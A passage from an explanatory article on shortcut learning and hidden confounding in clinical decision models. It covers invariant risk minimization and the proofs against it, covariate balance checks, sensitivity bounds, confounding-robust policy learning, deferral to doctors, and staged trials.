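On one set of real chest X-rays, six to eight of 13 detectors found that networks encoded the patient's sex. Without the three unreliable detectors, the count was three to five of ten. A network may also encode a patient's sex without using it in the diagnosis, and changing the feature is a better test of whether the network relies on it. The program needs recorded attributes, which is also the main limitation of G-AUDIT.

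### Training on the differences between hospitals

A team could instead try to prevent the network from learning shortcuts. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out that the usual practice of mixing all the data before training discards useful information. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that grass isn't part of what makes something a cow.

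Their method, IRM for short, keeps the data from each source apart and calls each source an environment. It divides the model into a part Φ that turns the input into features and a part w that turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ as the error in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), such that w is the best choice for Φ in every environment

Φ has to leave out the grass, because otherwise the best w would give it a different weight in each country, which would break the condition.

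The condition is hard to enforce in a neural network, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here w is a single number that multiplies all the model's outputs. The slope is zero if scaling every output slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. The setting λ determines how much a zero slope matters compared with accuracy.

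Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on handwritten digits that they had coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so the shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. The colour agreed with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training achieved 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test. IRM achieved 70.8% on the training data and 66.9% on the test, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a network trained on grey digits.

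### Proofs and benchmarks against IRM

Two environments were enough for the coloured digits because colour was the only unstable feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that in a simple linear setting, IRM needs more environments than there are unstable features, or its solution will rely on some of them. A dataset from three hospitals could easily have dozens of unstable features, including markers, scanners, image compression and patient position. For non-linear models, Rosenfeld et al. proved that a predictor can satisfy the penalised objective almost perfectly and look nearly ideal on the training data, yet behave like an ordinary model at a sufficiently different site, getting almost every case wrong if the unstable patterns reverse there.

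Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can fail even with unlimited data. In their example, the label is +1 or −1 and there are two features. The stable feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The unstable feature agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

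| Method | Error in the two training environments | Error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the exact condition | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the penalty | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version does worse than ordinary training. It predicts about 0.96 when both clues point to +1, and about 0.29 when only the stable one does. The best prediction when both point to +1 is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, so the exact condition rules this model out. But multiplying all its outputs by the same number wouldn't improve it in either environment, so the penalty is zero. All three models give the same yes-or-no answers in this example and differ only in confidence, which can still matter when a decision depends on a risk threshold.

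The benchmark results were also disappointing. Kamath and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had also co-written the original IRM paper. It found that ordinary training, with current networks and standard ways of varying the training images, did as well as the best methods designed to handle new environments.

Research on IRM continues. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends it to data without labels, and Pathak and colleagues still included it among the approaches to shortcuts in January 2026. Cajas and colleagues mention it as one of several methods that researchers usually apply in isolation. The proofs against it still hold, so a team that trains with IRM needs the other checks as much as a team that doesn't. The information IRM uses is useful even without the method. A team with data from several hospitals can check whether a feature predicts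 the outcome equally well in each, and investigate if it doesn't.

### Stable across sites, but not a cause

A feature whose relationship to the outcome is stable across settings may still be an effect of that outcome. Pneumonia causes haze on a chest X-ray in every hospital, which makes haze useful for diagnosis, but a treatment that only cleared the haze from the image would not cure the patient. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that in their model, the data would look the same whether the stable features were causes of the label or effects of it.

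A real cause can also look unstable. The treatment in the thousand-patient example helps severe cases more than mild ones, so it would save 7.5 lives per hundred patients in a hospital where half the cases are severe, but only 5.5 where a tenth are. If neither hospital recorded severity, a method that keeps only stable patterns might discard a treatment that works in both.

The most dangerous confounder for a decision policy is one that every site shares. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a predictor uses only the direct causes of the outcome if it is stable across all environments, including ones that don't exist yet, where somebody has intervened on any of the other variables. The pneumonia records came from 78 hospitals. If all 78 gave asthmatics the same extra care, the low death rate among asthmatics was stable across them, and IRM would not have removed it. The pattern would fail in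 a hospital that sent asthmatics home, but the records would not include such a hospital, because none would exist until somebody followed the model's advice.

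## Checking the estimated benefit of a policy before deployment

Confounding can account for a policy's estimated benefit even when the policy uses no known shortcuts. Analysts can look for signs of confounding in the old records and calculate how much of it would reverse the result. If the benefit is still in doubt, they have to test the policy on real cases.

### Do the compared patients look alike?

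If the importance weights used to compute a score like the AI Clinician's are right, the treated and untreated groups should have similar recorded patient features, or covariates, after weighting. Statisticians call this covariate balance.

Among the thousand patients, 80% of the treated were severely ill, compared with 20% of the untreated. If the hospital had recorded severity, the 400 treated severe patients would each have a weight of 1.25 and the 100 treated mild ones a weight of 5. Each set would then count as 500 patients, making the treated group half severe, and the same calculation would make the untreated group half severe too. Because severity wasn't recorded, every patient has a weight of 2. A recorded feature that played no part in the doctors' decisions, such as sex, would still be balanced between the groups, but severity would remain at 80% in one and 20% in the other. Checking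 the balance of recorded features can therefore help detect wrong weights, but it can't rule out a confounder that wasn't recorded.

Medical statisticians often check whether weighting has made the groups they compare more alike, but researchers in offline reinforcement learning seldom do. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to sepsis records prepared as in the AI Clinician study, with 25 dose combinations and up to 18 four-hour steps. They trained a model of how doctors chose doses, used it to weight the patients, and compared patients who had received different sequences of doses. On held-out data, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps. After that, the groups were less alike than they were without weighting. When the researchers considered only the five fluid levels,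 the improvement lasted four steps.

The number of possible dose sequences grows 25-fold with every step, so each sequence soon has very few patients, some with enormous weights. Analysts usually control such weights by capping them or dividing them by their total. The researchers showed that both methods made weighting misleadingly appear to improve balance, or at least do no harm, at every step. After enough steps every patient reaches the cap, so all patients have the same weight and the comparison is the same as the unweighted one. Dividing by the total has a similar effect once hardly any patients share a sequence.

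According to Spear and colleagues, either the sepsis studies suffer from confounding or a poor model of the doctors' choices, or the existing balance measures don't work over so many steps. They conclude that the studies can't be considered statistically robust in either case.

Two problems with the measure favour the second reading. The researchers divide each difference between groups by its standard error and look for a result below 0.25, a threshold taken from work that used a different divisor. Chance alone makes a ratio like theirs about 0.8 on average, so even a randomised trial would usually fail. The measure also counts the effects of earlier treatment as imbalance. If a vasopressor raises blood pressure in the first step, patients who received it should have higher blood pressure in the second step than patients who didn't. A fairer test would compare patients with the same past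 treatment who receive different doses next. The study therefore doesn't establish that the sepsis policies are confounded, though nobody has shown that the groups behind them are balanced.

### Outcomes the treatment cannot affect

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment can't influence. If the treatment seems to affect it, something else must differ between the groups.

In a well-known example, older people who had been vaccinated against flu died much less often in winter than those who hadn't. But they were also less likely to die in the weeks before flu began to circulate, when the vaccine couldn't have been protecting them from it. Healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, so part of the apparent benefit in winter came from their better health.

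The hospital in the example could check for confounding using anything that happened before treatment. Suppose 70% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones arrived by ambulance. Then 58% of the treated patients came by ambulance, compared with 22% of the untreated. The drug can't have caused this difference, so the two groups were different from the start. Adjusting for ambulance arrival would reduce the treatment's apparent harm from 15 points to 8.5, but the result would still have the wrong sign because ambulance arrival is only a rough indicator of severity.

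A negative control can detect a confounder only if the confounder also affects the control outcome. The vasopressin study's comparison of odd and even hours therefore couldn't detect hidden severity, which raises the risk in both.

### Bounds for the thousand patients

The marginal sensitivity model, a form of sensitivity analysis that the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, limits how far a hidden confounder can change the odds of treatment:

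1/L ≤ (true odds of treatment) / (recorded odds of treatment) ≤ L

The recorded odds depend only on what is in the file, while the true odds also depend on the hidden confounder. If L is 1, the file contains every confounder.

The hospital treated half of its patients, so the odds of treatment estimated without severity are 1 to 1 for everyone. If L is 4, a patient's true odds can be between 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, or a 20% to 80% chance of treatment. A treated patient's weight is 1 divided by that chance, so it lies between 1.25 and 5. The analyst doesn't know each patient's weight, but the weights of the 500 treated patients must add up to 1,000 because they have to represent all 1,000 patients.

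To find the highest death rate that treating everyone could produce, the analyst gives each of the 335 treated survivors the lowest weight, 1.25. The survivors then represent 419 of the 1,000 people, and the treated patients who died represent the other 581, a death rate of 58.1%. To find the lowest death rate, the analyst gives the weight of 1.25 to each of the 165 treated patients who died. They then represent 206 people, a death rate of 20.6%. The same steps give the range for treating nobody.

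| L | Deaths if nobody is treated | Deaths if everyone is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 15% to 22.5% | 27.5% to 41.3% |
| 1.83 | 13.9% to 25.5% | 25.5% to 46.8% |
| 4 | 11.3% to 45% | 20.6% to 58.1% |
| True rate | 30% | 22.5% |

Treating nobody looks better when L is below 1.83, where the two ranges meet. The doctors treated severe patients with odds of 4 to 1 and mild ones with odds of 1 to 4, so the true strength is 4. The ranges overlap heavily at that value, and the data can't show which policy is better. An analyst who knew the true strength would not mistakenly stop the treatment, but still wouldn't learn that treating everyone is best.

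The ranges are wide partly because the model limits only the confounder's link with treatment. It lets the confounder predict death as strongly as the weights permit, and severity doesn't predict death that strongly. The E-value limits the confounder's links with both treatment and death. The ranges also don't account for chance, which would widen them further in a real study.

### Policies that must beat current practice

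In the hospital's records, 25.5% of patients died under the doctors' own decisions, and calculating this rate requires no assumption about confounding. A cautious hospital could therefore change its practice only if the new policy would have a lower death rate even in the worst case.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) builds a learning method on this idea. For each candidate policy, the method finds the weights within the allowed range that make the policy look worst compared with a baseline, such as the current standard of care. It then picks the policy whose worst-case result is best. If no candidate reliably beats the baseline, the method keeps the baseline. With enough data, the chosen policy should do no worse than the baseline as long as the true confounding lies within the assumed limits.

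Kallus and Zhou tested their method on data from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study of hormone therapy and a randomised trial at the same time. They learned policies from the confounded observational records and evaluated them on the trial data. For a variety of possible treatment effects, their method could improve on the baseline, while ordinary learning from the same records caused harm.

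The guarantee can fail if the assumed limit L is too low. If the hospital assumes L = 4, treating nobody could lead to a death rate of 45%, so it keeps the doctors' practice, which has a death rate of 25.5%. If it assumes L = 1.5, the worst case for treating nobody is 22.5%, so the method would recommend stopping the treatment, and 30% of patients would die.

### Small biases over many decisions

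The bounds become much less useful when a policy makes a series of decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the actions have no effect. Half the patients have a hidden trait that guarantees a good outcome, and the other half lack it and have a bad outcome. If the trait doubles the odds that a doctor chooses action 1 at each step, and its absence halves them, then 67% of the patients who receive action 1 at the first step have the trait. The share rises to 97% among those who receive it five times in a row and 99.9% among those who receive it ten times in a row. "Always choose action 1" would therefore look almost perfect, even with more records of the same kind, although only half of the patients would do well under any policy.

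Over a long treatment, even a weak confounder can do the same. If unrecorded facts change the odds by at most 10% at each decision, a patient's importance weight over 18 four-hour steps can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.1¹⁸, or about 5.6.

Namkoong and colleagues get useful bounds by assuming that hidden facts influence only one known decision. In a sepsis simulation with five decisions, an unrecorded illness affected whether doctors gave antibiotics on arrival, and doctors based later decisions on recorded measurements. The method could show that immediate antibiotics were better even if the illness made one patient's odds of receiving them up to 5.6 times another's. The true factor was 5, and a simpler bound stopped being informative at 1.75. In a second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, ordinary evaluation ranked the worse of two policies higher, and the bounds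 correctly showed that confounding could explain its lead.

The assumption suits a case where an expert makes the first decision and staff then follow a protocol. It is a poor fit for vasopressor doses, because a doctor at the bedside sees unrecorded signs at every step. The method can still reject a policy, because if confounding in one decision could explain the estimated gain, confounding in several decisions could too. Rawat describes other bounds for long series of decisions, including some that assume the hidden factor doesn't carry over from one step to the next. A decision to move a patient to comfort care would break that assumption, because it affects every later dose.

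### Treatments the doctors hardly ever gave

Sparse data, like hidden confounding, is a reason to report a range. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment that researchers built from the Boston intensive-care records so that they could score any policy exactly. The records contain enough cases to estimate the results of only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of patient state and action. For the others, the environment assumes that an action works as well as the average of the actions with enough cases in that state, though it can instead assume that the patient dies.

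A policy that picks doses at random saves 78% of patients under the first rule, about the same as the doctors, but only 1% under the second. The researchers proved that the second rule gives a lower limit for any policy, and that the first gives an upper limit if the rare actions have no hidden benefit. They count one policy as better than another only if its lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit.

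When at least one of the two policies uses rare actions, the records alone are enough to determine which policy is better in 6.6% of comparisons. The share rises to 46.3% if the losing policy's rare actions have no hidden benefit. In half of the comparisons that need this assumption, the conclusion no longer holds if the rare actions provide even 9% of their largest possible benefit. The calculation treats the recorded results of familiar actions as correct, so confounding would add to the uncertainty.

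### Worst-case learning on twelve Atari games

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies the worst-case approach to neural networks. In its experiments, a trained program played twelve Atari games while a second program learned from its play. The trained program saw the whole screen, but the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, the learner couldn't see the opponent's bat. The trained program tended to hit the ball to the centre only when its opponent was stuck in a corner, so a shot to the centre looked better in the records than it is.

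Their method modifies deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value Q(s, x) of taking action x in state s. The modified estimate is a lower limit:

Q(s, x) = P(x | s) × [r + γV(s′)] + P(not x | s) × [a + γV(worst)]

The first part is the usual calculation, with r, V and γ as in the sepsis studies, averaged over the records in which the player took action x. The second part covers the records in which the player took another action, and assumes that x would have earned the lowest possible reward, a, and led to the worst next state. The method needs no value for L because it sets no limit on the confounding.

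The new method averaged 1.04 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the program with the full screen scores 1. Two ordinary versions that learned from the same play scored 0.10 and 0.09. A third, which trained directly on the partly hidden screen, scored 0.13 in a run of one million steps, although it started to learn in runs of more than three million.

This result is less general than it looks. The researchers hid information that a player doesn't need, such as the score and the opponent's position, whereas the severity of a patient's illness matters when choosing treatment. The method also gives low values to actions the recorded player seldom took, so its policy stays close to that of a very good player. The ordinary versions in the comparison lacked this penalty, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from handling confounding.

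On the thousand patients, the same rule would make the wrong choice. Half the patients went untreated and 82% of them survived, so the lower limit on survival if nobody is treated is 0.5 × 0.82, or 41%. The other half were treated and 67% of them survived, so the lower limit if everyone is treated is about 34%. The rule therefore treats nobody. It correctly guarantees that at least 41% survive, but the actual survival rate would be 70%, compared with 74.5% under the doctors. A policy with the best worst case can still be worse than current practice, which is why Kallus and Zhou's comparison with a baseline matters.

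### Leaving some cases to the doctor

The person who made the original decision could usually see a confounder that is missing from the data. Several methods therefore let a policy pass a case to a human expert. Researchers call this deferral.

Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, give a small example, restated here in medical terms. Drug A helps half the patients by 2 points and does nothing for the rest. Drug B helps the rest by 1 point and does nothing for the first half. A doctor who can usually tell the groups apart gives 80% of patients the right drug, for an average gain of 1.2 points. In the records, patients on drug A gained an average of 1.6, so an algorithm that treats this figure as the drug's true effect gives everyone drug A, for a real average gain of only 1.0. With L = 4, the method's worst-case estimate for drug A is also 1.0, below the doctor's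 1.2, so the method leaves the decision to the doctor.

The simplest rule for deferral is to act when the ranges for the two treatments don't overlap and ask the doctor when they do. For the thousand patients, this rule would send every case to the doctors at L = 4 and none at L = 1.5. In *When to Act and When to Ask*, Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024) also consider how well the expert's past decisions turned out. They tested their method on records of premature babies with simulated outcomes and a simulated expert, who always made the best choice for the 59% of babies whose mothers had worked during pregnancy. The combined system did best when it deferred about 60% of cases, and it beat the expert at every value of L they tried.

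Researchers still disagree about the best rule for when to defer. In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that Gao and Yin's method can give extreme weights to a few rare cases. They also object that Ghoummaid and Shalit's method relies on each patient's single recorded outcome, which depends partly on chance. Their method makes deferral more likely the more the ranges overlap, and it did better than the earlier methods on artificial and partly artificial data.

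Most of these tests used simulated human experts. Ghoummaid and Shalit point out that their method assumes the same expert will keep deciding the same way after the system is deployed. A doctor who receives only the difficult cases may become more careful, or take the referral itself as a sign that something is wrong. Deferral also saves little work if the confounding is strong, because most cases then go to the doctor.

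### How to choose L

The true value of L can't be determined from the records because they don't include the hidden confounder. Namkoong and colleagues advise consulting the doctors who made the decisions. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) bases the choice on policymakers' prior beliefs, unless another method provides credible limits. A randomized experiment can provide them, though few hospitals have one on record. In a study of job training, for example, officials had decided at random who was eligible. This gives a range for the training's effect that doesn't depend on L, and the analyst can see how large L must be before the range that does depend on it is comparable.

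According to Ghoummaid and Shalit, analysts typically compare the hidden confounder with recorded ones by leaving out a recorded feature and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. In the invented hospital, doctors treated 72.5% of the patients who came by ambulance, so their odds of treatment were 2.6 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 overall. The true value of L is 4, so an analyst who chose L = 2.6 would set it too low, even though ambulance arrival is an obvious sign of severity.

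A less obvious flaw in the benchmark is that recording another relevant feature can improve the estimate but increase the L required. If the hospital keeps ambulance arrival in its model, the L needed to cover severity rises to 10.5. A mild patient who came by ambulance had true odds of 1 to 4, but the odds estimated from the records are now 2.6 to 1. A value of L that experts considered reasonable in one study can therefore be far too low in another.

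Setting L too low gives false confidence, and setting it too high makes the policy so cautious that it offers little benefit. In an artificial test, Gao and Yin's system beat the human decision-makers only when the assumed L was fairly close to the true one. Ghoummaid and Shalit's method was less sensitive to the choice of L in the same test. They suggest that a team could instead set L so that the system defers as many cases as its staff can handle. This is practical, but L then depends on staff capacity and no longer supports a guarantee about confounding.

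Developers have an incentive to believe that any missing confounder is weak. It is more transparent to report the confounder strength at which the conclusion changes, 1.83 for the thousand patients, and let readers judge whether a confounder that strong could be missing. Doctors who knew that the file omitted severity would probably think one could be.

### Silent running

In silent running, a policy makes recommendations alongside doctors or loan officers, but nobody sees or acts on its recommendations, so it puts patients at almost no risk. Silent running can reveal that a laboratory result arrives too late for the decision, that a new scanner changes the scores, or that the policy disagrees with doctors far more often than expected.

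Running a policy silently can't show whether it would have done better than the doctor when the two disagree, because each patient still receives the doctor's choice. If the hospital ran "treat nobody" silently on another thousand patients, it would again see death rates of 18% among the untreated and 33% among the treated.

Disagreements between the policy and the doctors can still help to find the missing confounder. If a researcher asks the doctors why they treated patients for whom the policy recommended no treatment, many will answer that the patient was severely ill. The hospital can then start recording severity. A sample of cases would be enough, but the researcher should ask while the doctors still remember the patients.

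### Staged release and randomised trials

In a staged release, a hospital first uses the policy for a few patients or on one ward, and stops if something goes wrong. Namkoong and colleagues recommend such a test before wide use in any high-risk application. A staged release limits harm, but it doesn't remove confounding. If the first ward has healthier patients, or deaths were already falling, the policy will look better than it is. Randomly choosing which wards start first makes the comparison fair, provided there are enough wards.

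A randomised trial removes confounding, so it measures the effect of the policy directly, including how doctors respond to its advice. The result applies to the hospitals and patients in the trial, and it may change if the policy or the care around it changes.

The number of patients a trial needs depends heavily on its design. Suppose the invented hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting that "treat nobody" is worse than its doctors. If it randomly assigns every patient to the policy or to a doctor, it needs about 3,100 patients, because the two often make the same choice, which narrows the gap in death rates to 30% under the policy and 25.5% under the doctors. If a doctor decides first and the hospital randomises only the patients for whom the policy disagrees, the rates are 42% and 33%, and about 900 patients are enough, though the hospital would have to see about 1,800 to find them.

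The second trial is also harder to justify, since it withholds treatment from patients whose doctors want to treat them. Ethics committees generally accept randomisation only where experts are unsure which option is better. This standard rules out sending asthmatics with pneumonia home, but a hospital can often randomise which doctors receive the policy's advice.

Most trials are too small to detect rare harms. If none of n patients suffers a certain harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To be reasonably sure that a policy causes a fatal error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients, a hospital would need to apply it to about 30,000 patients without a fatal error. A dosing policy could reach that many patients only after release, so monitoring has to continue after deployment.

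### What regulators ask for

In 2021 the American, Canadian and British regulators of medical devices jointly published ten guiding principles, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. They cover testing under clinically relevant conditions, with test plans that consider potential confounding factors, and monitoring after release. They also emphasise how well people and the model perform together. The principles are not binding, and they don't prescribe a randomised trial or a method for dealing with a confounder missing from the data.

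Anyone with the records can calculate the value of L at which a promised benefit disappears, but neither these principles nor the US bank supervisors' 2026 guidance on model risk requires developers to report it.
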